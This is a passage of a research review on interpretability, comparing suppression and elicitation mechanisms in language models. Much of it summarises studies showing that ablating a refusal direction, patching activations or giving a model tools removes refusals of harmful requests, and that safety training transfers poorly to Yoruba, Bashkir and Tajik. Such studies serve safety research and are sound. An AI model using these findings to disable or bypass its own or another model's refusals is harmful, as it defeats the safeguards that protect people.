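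The problem also arises in text other than sentences about John and Mary. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out a whole attention layer led another to compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for predicting which heads will compensate, and its predictions correlated with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests. Those tests included removing heads that continue repeated sequences. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

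Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does: the compensating parts were already pushing against the removed part before anyone removed it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. They then changed the core's signal step by step, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution of most later parts followed a straight line:

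contribution = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is what the part contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the core. With *own* = 1 and γ = −3, a part contributes −2 in the normal model, 1 when the core is neutral and 4 when the core is reversed. γ is the same in all three cases, even though the part appears to compensate for the change in the core.

Of the 81 later parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 opposed the core in this way and 16 reinforced it. That ratio is weak evidence about models in general, because they chose parts whose weights link them to words for truth and falsehood. They also studied a single task with a one-word answer, so Rushing and Nanda's more varied picture may still be right for ordinary text. But the formula matters for any comparison of suppression with elicitation, because a neuron with a negative γ can suppress the correct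 verdict in the normal model and support it once the core is reversed. An experimenter who classifies such a neuron from a single ablation may get its role wrong.

### Suppression neurons across training runs

A mechanism that appears in every training run is more general than one that depends on the random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 Medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

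"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" reports prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a related set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them. One prediction neuron promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years, and one suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. In all five GPT2 models studied, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

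Suppression neurons were much more active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain. They propose that the model combines many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, to predict more reliably whether a year comes next. On this account, suppression neurons usually adjust how likely an output is without blocking it.

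The pattern across layers is more general than the individual neurons. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other training runs, meaning one that responded to the same inputs. In the later layers, nearly all of these "universal" neurons raised the scores of some set of tokens, lowered them, or did both. Neurons that promote tokens and neurons that suppress them therefore both recur, but Gurnee and colleagues do not report that suppression neurons recur more reliably.

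*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 Small models. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and the figure was above 90% in the last two layers. This is evidence that universal neurons persist during continued training on the same kind of text, which is a milder test than fine-tuning on something new. The study did not separate suppression neurons from prediction neurons, so we cannot tell from it which kind lasts longer.

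### Copying develops before suppression

If suppression corrects other parts of the model, it should develop after them. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested this on the same kind of sentence about two names. For a period early in training, Pythia models choose the wrong name, the one that appears twice, more often than the right one. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it was still getting better at predicting text in general.

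Dahiya and Blondin found heads that were already copying the repeated name at this stage. Replacing these heads' output with an average from prompts without a repeated name made the models favour the correct name more. They then traced the head that did most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model back through training, and transplanted its final weights into the early model. The last column gives the share of the eventual improvement that this transplant alone produced.

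| Model | Attention to the repeated name at the lowest point | Attention at the end of training | Improvement from the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.9% | 93.4% | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 6.2% | 33.6% | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4% | 52.7% | 40.5% |

A head chosen for its importance at the end of training is likely to look unimportant at the start, so the attention figures alone would be weak evidence. The transplant is more convincing because it shows that the early models lacked something this head later supplied. Two GPT-2 training runs showed a similar order of events. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once there is copying to correct, or the order may come from the training data.

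*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that a model's copying heads had an equally large effect at two widely separated points in training, although other heads had begun to determine the answer in between. A finished model can therefore contain both a strong tendency to copy and the parts that restrain it.

### Declining to answer about unfamiliar names

Some models combine inhibitory parts into a circuit that controls whether they answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a circuit with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, each with its own direction. In Gemma 2 models, they found one feature that is active on names the model can recall facts about and another that is active on names it cannot. Both worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. Ferrando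 and colleagues selected the features for this breadth, so the result shows that general features exist, but not that they are typical.

They then asked the 2-billion-weight chat model 100 questions about unfamiliar names. If the behaviour is declining to answer, the unknown-name feature elicits it and the known-name feature suppresses it. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time for all four kinds of name, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, so elicitation had the larger effect here. Erasing the unknown-name direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, so removing the elicitation mechanism worked better than strengthening the suppression mechanism. However, the added signal was about twice the size of the residual stream, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

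Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for known people and known answers inhibit this group, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it responds that it has no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

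The same circuit can produce a false answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the known-answer features, the model eventually declined to answer. Suppression can therefore generalize too widely, in this case from recognising a person to answering any question about them.

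Lindsey and colleagues found the circuit harder to control than this account suggests. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they identified only part of the mechanism. The circuit also comes from more than one stage of training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, before chat training, and suggest that chat training repurposed them.

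### Induction heads and the comparison with copying

Of the known components that promote tokens, induction heads apply most widely. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines them as heads that, when the current token appeared earlier in the text, attend to the token that followed it and promote that token as the next one. After "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", an induction head promotes "Dursley". The rule works on random tokens, so it does not depend on the subject or even on the text making sense. The same study counted 13 to 15 such heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues call induction heads the most general circuits found in language models.

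In GPT-2 Small, attention head L10H7 does nearly the opposite of an induction head, on the same range of text. It has little to suppress unless an earlier part of the model predicts a repeated word, so it can act about as widely as copying does, but hardly more widely. Suppression may not depend on earlier copying in every model. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which a copy-suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and cannot respond to its output.

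*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two fairly, because it measures copying and anti-copying heads on the same prompts. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the sentence for the model to complete. Copying heads favour "Indonesian", and anti-copying heads favour "English".

In GPT-2, multiplying two anti-copying heads' attention to the false answer by 10 raised the number of correct completions from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But this depended heavily on whether the rest of the prompt hinted at the right answer, as "Australian" hints at "Australia". The model was correct 71% of the time with such a hint and 23% of the time without one. Without a hint, it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. As in the memorization experiments, suppressing the copied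 answer removed it but did not reliably produce the correct one. The heads also suppressed true statements. When the prompt stated the correct answer, the model repeated it less than 70% of the time with the same increase in attention.

Campregher and colleagues then sorted the prompts by whether the answer was a place, a language or an organisation. In Pythia-6.9B, the strongest copying head promoted the copied answer in all three categories. The strongest anti-copying head had an effect for places and languages but almost none for organisations. This is the opposite of what one would expect if suppression generally applied more broadly than promotion. However, some weaker copying heads were as specialised as the anti-copying head, and one head promoted copying for places and opposed it for languages.

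Unlike most of the other studies, the comparison holds the behaviour and the prompts fixed. But it covers only three categories of answer, and it measures what each head adds to the logits without testing how strengthening or removing the head affects each category. In GPT-2, the main copying and anti-copying heads all contributed in every category, with varying strength. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads become more specialised as models grow, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, either of which could explain the difference.

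## The refusal direction across languages, request types and settings

Copy-suppressing heads develop while a model learns to predict text. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly later, in safety training, much of it in English. People then use the same models in many other languages and increasingly let them operate software, so refusal is a good test of how well a mechanism generalizes. This report counts the refusal direction as an elicitation mechanism. Researchers can ablate it to remove refusals or add it to induce them.

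### The original experiment

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions at many points in each model and used separate prompts to choose one. That direction was enough to control refusal, so refusal seemed to depend on a single dimension of an activation space with thousands. But the prompts were in English and the refusals concerned harmful content, so the experiment did not show whether the same direction controls refusals in other languages or for other reasons.

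### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the English prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They gave chat models 572 harmful requests in each language and measured the compliance rate, the share of requests a model did not refuse. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

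Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance substantially in every language. Ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language where the models normally refuse. Adding the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance to near zero in most languages.

In these languages, inducing refusals carried over about as well as removing them, even though the method favours removal. Wang and colleagues chose each direction by how much ablating it reduced refusals, and like Arditi and colleagues, they ablated it at every layer but added it at only one.

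Yoruba was the exception: in Gemma-2-9B, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance only to 28%. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Because Yoruba is a single exception, the result could be peculiar to that language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, three languages with relatively little text and software for training models. The first three rows of the table give compliance rates for the English direction.

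| | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English direction ablated | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| English direction added | 1% | 41% | 43% |
| Share of possible rise, ablation | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Share of possible fall, addition | 96% | 53% | 53% |

The last two rows correct for a ceiling effect. Compliance in Bashkir starts at 87.9%, so it cannot rise by more than 12.1 points, and a rise of 9.8 points looks small even though it is most of what was possible. Ivanova divides the rise by the room for it:

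(97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9) = 9.8 / 12.1 ≈ 0.81

Dividing each fall by the starting rate gives the corresponding figures for addition, which do not appear in the paper.

The corrected figures show that the English direction also applies to languages in which safety training had little effect. When the model refuses a request in Bashkir or Tajik, it relies largely on the same mechanism as in English, but few requests activate it. Safety training seems to determine how often requests in a language activate the mechanism more than whether the mechanism works in that language.

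In Bashkir and Tajik, removing refusal by ablation also achieved a larger share of the possible change than installing it by addition. Gemma-2-9B's results in Yoruba are similar, at about 70% for ablation and half for addition. But these shares are measured on different requests. In Bashkir, ablation has to work only on the 12% of requests that the model already refuses, where the refusal mechanism is evidently active, while addition has to work on the other 88%. In absolute terms, addition changed the outcome more, by 47 points compared with 10. Adding the direction more strongly might have produced more refusals, since the best strength varies between prompts.

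Ivanova then computed directions from the other languages. Ablating the Belarusian direction brought compliance to between 90% and 97% in all four languages, although the increase in Bashkir was only 13% of the possible rise. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did worse, and ablating the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir itself from 88% to 72%. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, because ablating it raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, or 63% of the possible rise.

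A difference in means can isolate refusal only if harmful prompts usually trigger it. In Bashkir and Tajik they usually don't, so the resulting direction probably reflects other differences between the two sets of prompts. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but they were more alike in later layers. The Bashkir direction's failure may therefore mean that the method missed the refusal mechanism, so it is only weak evidence that Bashkir has a different one from English.

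These results come from one model and from machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Any answer that isn't a refusal also counts as compliance, even a confused one. In Belarusian, ablation raised compliance to almost 100%, but only 91% of attacks succeeded. The gap could be larger in languages the model handles less well.

### Why a shared direction does not guarantee refusal

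A model's refusal direction can be the same in every language even though requests produce different activations along it. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation reaches 5 along this direction. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones average 1, while in Bashkir the averages are 4 and 3. The model would then refuse most harmful requests in English but answer almost all requests in Bashkir.

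Ablation sets every request's position along the direction to 0, so the model stops refusing in both languages. Adding 2 moves harmful Bashkir requests to 6 and harmless ones to 5, and the model refuses both. The direction controls whether the model refuses, while earlier parts of the model determine how far along it each request lies. Adding the direction can therefore make the model refuse more requests without enabling it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

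Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, but that harmful and harmless requests lay closer together in languages other than English. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups. The researchers also shifted activations along the average difference in activations between harmful requests that a model had answered and those it had refused. Shifting refused requests towards the answered ones removed 20% to 70% of the refusals. Shifting answered requests the other way made the model refuse nearly all of them, so causing refusals was easier than removing them in this test.

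Both language studies measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova obtained 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and less than 0.09 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. These scores roughly match how often the model refuses in each language. The scores from Wang and colleagues match refusal rates less well. In two of their three models, Yoruba scored higher than German, although both models refuse far more often in German, so separation alone evidently does not produce refusals. In the example above, two groups averaging 4 and 1 would be well separated, but the model would still answer both.

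### Refusals for other reasons

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that they cannot carry out, or that treat them as human. Much of the dispute over whether refusal has one direction or many is about these cases. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech and help with crimes to incomplete questions. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and the safety-related directions were generally closer to one another than to the rest.

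Adding almost any of these directions had the same effect. At the strength chosen for Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Ablation generalized much less. On a test set that mixed all 11 kinds, ablating a single direction removed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to about 40% in Llama-3-8B, and 1% to more than 70% in Qwen-7B.

An intervention that elicits refusal carried over between kinds of request, while one that suppresses refusal mostly did not, which is the reverse of the memorization result. Some of the uniformity is due to the high strength, because a strong enough push toward refusal makes the model refuse everything. At a lower strength, the safety-related directions made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless requests, compared with 38% to 40% for the directions from incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing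 requests.

The poor transfer of ablation may also be weaker evidence than it seems that different kinds of refusal use different mechanisms. Two of the directions tested on Gemma came from different selections of prompts in the same safety dataset, WildGuardMix. Ablating one removed 2% of the refusals in the mixed set, and ablating the other removed 76%. Differences between kinds of refusal cannot explain that gap, so some of the 11 directions may be poor estimates of a shared mechanism.

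Ablating a safety direction in Gemma removed most safety refusals but left many refusals of other kinds. Joad and colleagues found that, in each safety category, the model still refused at most 15% of the requests it had previously refused, compared with 34% to 45% in the four non-safety categories. They propose that all refusals share a core of internal features, and that each kind also has some features of its own.

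The added features seem to affect how a model refuses. With the direction from humanizing requests, Gemma cited its own limitations as the reason, even when the request was harmful. To check that this did not just reflect the prompts' subject matter, Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts as requests on the same topics but beyond the model's abilities, then recomputed the direction. Refusals that cited such limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the prompts as incomplete questions had no such effect, so making a model refuse is easier than making it refuse for a particular reason.

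Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a clearer separation between two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Without intervention, the model refused all requests for harmful content and all questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Switching off features linked to harmful content reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off features linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. These percentages are rough because each category had only 10 to 20 prompts.

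The second result shows that a model can stop refusing without answering. According to a judge model's labels, the ablation mostly turned formal refusals into evasive replies. Only 10% of the responses were neither refusals nor evasive replies, so the model still disclosed very little.

Inducing refusal worked less well than removing it. When Khindkar and Povarova activated the same two sets of features on 50 harmless questions, the model refused 8 with one set and 7 with the other. Joad and colleagues obtained refusals almost every time, probably because their intervention was much stronger. Khindkar and Povarova raised the features only to their average level on the relevant kind of prompt. Whether inducing or removing refusal appears to generalize better can therefore depend on how large an addition the experimenter allows.

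In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals made because the model was instructed to decline every request. They tested one to five directions at a time in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction was enough to induce or remove safety refusals, and different ways of computing it could work equally well. But ablating that direction had little effect on the instructed refusals.

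Directions computed from examples of refusing and agreeing did not solve the problem. In Llama, the benefit of adding more directions largely levelled off at three, and ablating as many as five was still ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also made much of the text incoherent. One possible reason is that Wang, Miehling and colleagues computed these directions at the end of completed responses, so they may represent what a finished refusal looks like rather than the earlier decision to refuse.

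The answer to the dispute depends on the type of refusal. When a model refuses harmful content, one well-chosen direction can be used to induce or suppress the refusal, and more than one such direction exists. Refusals with other causes overlap with this mechanism but do not depend on it entirely.

### Refusal when a model can use tools

Models that refuse harmful requests in conversation may carry them out when they can use tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks in several forms. In one form, the model could only reply in text. In another, it could see tools for carrying out the task but was told to reply in prose. In a third, it was told to use the tools. The figures are the percentage of requests refused.

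| Model | Text only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Refusals fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the fall. Part of that effect came from a general instruction to emit tool calls, and without that instruction the range was 23% to 62%. Prompting the model to act as an agent without offering it tools made little consistent difference.

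The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from ordinary conversations and used it to score requests in the tool setting. When they compared one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

The models' threshold for refusing changed when they had tools. At the same score along the harm direction, they tended to refuse in conversation but comply with tools, especially if the score was low. In the earlier example, this would be like raising the threshold from 5 to 7. An addition tuned on conversations might then be too weak for tool use, whereas ablation would have no threshold to overcome.

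The internal harm signal also changed somewhat between settings. In the seven models other than GPT-OSS-20B, Rodríguez and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to the signal in each setting. Disabling a setting's own top neurons weakened its signal more than disabling the other setting's. Part of the gap in refusals may still come from different scoring methods, because a judge model scored the conversations, while the researchers scored tool use by checking for the relevant tool calls.

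### Mismatched generalization

These gaps fit an explanation of why safety training fails that Alexander Wei and colleagues named mismatched generalization in 2023. A model learns to handle many kinds of input during its initial training on large amounts of text, but safety training covers only some of them, so the model may understand a request without having learned to refuse it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) cites this idea and conflicts between a model's objectives as possible reasons why harmful requests sometimes succeed.

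Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the mismatch has persisted but is uneven. Gemma-2-9B complied with fewer than 8% of harmful requests in every language that Wang and colleagues tested except Yoruba, so safety training can carry over to many languages. The much higher compliance rates in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik show that it does not carry over to all of them. The tool experiments also show a mismatch between settings that use the same language.

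The internal evidence also suggests that similar failures can have different causes. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model barely separates harmful from harmless requests at the layer where researchers measured refusal. When the model has tools, the separation largely remains, but the model needs a stronger signal before it refuses. More training data in Bashkir might help with the language problem but would do little for the problem with tools.

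*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigated why a model might recognise that something is wrong and still not refuse. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. The directions that represent moral content were almost fully formed by the end of initial training, when their cosine similarity to their final state was 0.999. The base model's closest equivalent of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the finished chat model's refusal direction. Later training therefore built most of the refusal mechanism separately from the model's existing moral knowledge.

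Reblitz-Richardson then patched activations between 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. As the patches covered more of the directions that represent moral content, their effect on the model's moral judgements grew from 5% to 66% of a full patch's effect, while their effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to respond mainly to a narrow signal of harm, not to most of the moral content the model uses in its judgements. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap includes zero.

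The same separation affects which abilities ablation damages. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to 0% but lowered the accuracy of moral judgements only from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, far more than random ablations did. Patching showed that refusal in Llama responds to moral content about as broadly as moral judgement does. Ablating the refusal direction may therefore impair other abilities in one model but not in another.

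The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Reblitz-Richardson found that the model's refusal direction resembles its harm direction, with a cosine of 0.49 during the reasoning, but did not use patching to test whether the harm signal causes the refusals. GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its weights, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that their account of the other seven models did not straightforwardly apply to it. They switched off extended reasoning where they could, so their results provide little evidence about how models refuse after extended reasoning.

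## Releasing a withheld answer and restoring a refusal

Liu and colleagues used the same method to remove refusal and to restore it, unlike the experiments that ablate or add a refusal direction. They copied activations between a run in which a model answers a question and a run in which it withholds the answer. A small patch released the answer, but restoring the refusal took a larger one. They call this difference "broken symmetry".

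### An A/B question, answered and withheld

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and questions with two options, A and B. In the answering run, the prompt asks for exactly A or B. In the withholding run, the prompt tells the model to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output "REFUSE". The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. A release patch copies activations from the answering run into the withholding run, and a withholding patch copies them the other way.

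Liu and colleagues measured three outcomes:

- whether a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could read the correct answer
- whether the correct letter had a higher logit than the wrong one at the end of the prompt
- whether the text that the model then wrote gave the answer or contained refusal wording, such as "cannot" or "sorry"

When told to withhold the answer, the unpatched model never gave it, but a linear probe identified the correct letter with perfect accuracy from the activations at the last position of the prompt. Probes did just as well on ordinary tasks where the model gives the answer, so an auditor cannot determine from a probe alone whether a model will output the answer it has computed.

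### Patching one position or several

A release patch at the last position put the correct letter ahead of the wrong one in 100% of cases, at every layer from 16 to 26. The matching withholding patch left the correct letter ahead in 50% of cases, which is both the chance level for two letters and the score of the withholding run without any patch. The withholding patch therefore moved the score all the way from the answering run's level to the withholding run's level. Liu and colleagues read the gap between 100% and 50% as evidence that suppression is harder to restore than to remove, but this measure does not show that the withholding patch failed.

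In the generated text, the model always gave the correct letter after a one-position release patch at layer 22 or 26, although half of its outputs also contained refusal wording. The one-position withholding patch reduced the answer rate from 100% to 50% at layer 16, 34% at layer 22 and 0% at layer 26, but it never produced a refusal. Patching one position is therefore enough to release an answer and, late in the model, to stop one, but not to produce a refusal.

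Liu and colleagues then widened the withholding patch. The figures are percentages of outputs.

| Positions patched | Answers, layer 16 | Refusals, layer 16 | Answers, layer 22 | Refusals, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 50 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Last two | 17 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Last three | 0 | 84 | 0 | 17 |
| Last four | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching more positions also helps release the answer cleanly. Patching three positions at layer 16 or 22 made the model give the answer every time, without adding refusal wording. The difference between releasing an answer and restoring a refusal depends heavily on the layer. At layer 16, the three-position patch released the answer in 100% of cases and restored the refusal in 84%, a modest difference. At layer 22, the figures were 100% and 17%.

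The last three positions hold formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, not any part of the question. Adding a fourth position, just before them, undid the whole gain at layer 16. Liu and colleagues suspect interference between positions but did not test every combination.

One possible reason for the asymmetry is that an answer here is a single letter, so only the next token matters, while a refusal can take several tokens. As the model generates a refusal, it still attends to the rest of the prompt, including the instruction to answer A or B. Refusing may also require signals from several positions at once, as in the AND gates proposed for recitation.

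### Removing and adding the average difference

Release patches are limited as evidence about suppression because they copy activations from a run that is about to output the correct letter. The patch may therefore supply the answer instead of undoing whatever suppresses it.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method that avoids this problem. They subtracted the answering run's activations from the withholding run's for 256 pairs of prompts and averaged the differences. The average accounted for 84% to 89% of the individual differences' squared length, so the instruction to withhold changes the activations in much the same way for every question. An average over many questions cannot contain the answer to a particular one, yet removing it from Qwen2.5-7B's activations could eliminate refusals and raise correct answers from 0% to 100%. Correct answers did not rise steadily with the strength of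 the removal. This is better evidence than the patches give that the answer stays intact and that the suppression is easy to undo.

The reverse test added the average difference, multiplied by a strength λ, to the answering run. With λ = 1, this shifts the activation by as much as the withholding instruction does on average. At layer 16, λ = 0.5 was enough to reduce answers from 100% to 0%, but refusals reached 84% only at λ = 2.

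An instruction to withhold information gives weak protection against someone who can edit the model's activations. Stopping an answer is also easy. Getting the model to refuse coherently is difficult, because it requires installing a behavior. Since answering was easy both to suppress and to restore, the results fit a gap between removing and installing behaviors better than a general advantage for suppression.

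### Does any overriding instruction behave this way?

Liu and colleagues tested whether any instruction that overrides the correct answer produces the same asymmetry by replacing the instruction to refuse with an instruction to output the wrong letter. In Qwen2.5-7B, one-position patches then restored the correct letter in 100% of cases and installed the wrong one in 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 83% and 100%. Patching can therefore work equally well in both directions, and overriding an answer does not by itself make the override hard to install.

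The wrong letter is a single token in the expected format. In another control, the model wrote whole sentences beginning with A or B. Patches changed the first letter every time in both directions, but they produced the exact sentence in 17% of cases when restoring the correct answer and 100% when installing the wrong one. Refusal shows the opposite pattern, so length alone doesn't explain why refusal is hard to install. However, both prompts in this control asked for a sentence, so the unpatched context still supported one.

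A closer comparison would be an instruction to output a neutral word outside the A/B format. Liu and colleagues tried "PASS", "NONE" and "SKIP", and a one-position patch released the correct answer every time. They don't report the reverse patch, from an answer to the neutral word. If "SKIP" were as hard to install as a refusal, the asymmetry would come from leaving the expected format and have little to do with refusing.

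### Llama, Mistral, Gemma and larger Qwen models

The table shows Liu and colleagues' best result in each model. The patches cover one position, and "difference" is the average difference between withholding and answering.

| Model | Answers after release patch | Refusals after withholding patch | Answers after removing difference | Refusals after adding difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 100% | 84% at double strength |
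| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 17% | 100% | Saturated at layer 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% | 50% | Saturated at layer 16 |
| Gemma-4-E4B and 26B | 100% | 0% | 100% | None |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

Releasing an answer was easier than restoring a refusal in every model where one-position patches changed the text at all. In the Gemma models, the averaged difference could only release answers, but in Llama and Mistral it could also reliably produce refusals at one of the three layers tested. For Llama, the paper gives conflicting figures, 0% and 66%, for how often the model still answered after the withholding patch.

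In the two larger Qwen models, the averaged difference did almost nothing, even though it accounted for 72% to 91% of the size of the individual differences. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding a direction that separates two behaviours does not guarantee control over them. That warning is sound, but the direction may have failed in the 32B model because they tested it at layers that were too early. They used layers 16, 22 and 26, which are late in the 28-layer 7B model. In the 32B model, one-position patches at those layers had no effect even on the logits, whereas release patches at layers 40 to 58 put the correct letter ahead every time.

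### Instructed refusals and refusals of harmful requests

The model in these experiments refuses a harmless question because the prompt tells it to. Tests by Wang, Miehling and colleagues suggest that this may involve a different mechanism from refusing a harmful request. The A/B format adds to the doubt, because *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that multiple-choice questions barely engage the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Activations for these questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.035 with that direction, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended versions that the model usually refused and 0.03 for benign questions. The model settled on a letter within a few middle layers, while an open-ended refusal built up gradually. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

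The mechanisms may still overlap. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from a mixture of 11 kinds of refusal, and ablating it reduced refusals broadly across those kinds. They did not include a plain instruction to withhold an answer among the kinds they studied.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests for speeches, social media threads and blog posts. They kept 66 of 108 candidate pairs, those in which the model reliably complied in one run and refused in the other. The results were weaker but similar:

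| Layer | Complied after release patch | Refused after withholding patch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 45% |
| 22 | 62% | 2% |
| 26 | 59% | 0% |

A larger set of 283 pairs gave nearly the same figures, but 253 of those pairs were speeches. The researchers selected pairs with stable behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence about harmful requests in general. At layer 16, where restoring refusal worked best, the gap was again much smaller than in later layers.

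Broader patches can restore refusals more reliably. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) patched 21 positions in a 27-billion-parameter model and restored 12 of 13 refusals. Applying a fixed average of those changes restored 11 of 15 refusals in new cases and caused 2 new refusals among 26 benign requests. An intervention that produces refusal can therefore carry over to new requests, at least within one narrow type.

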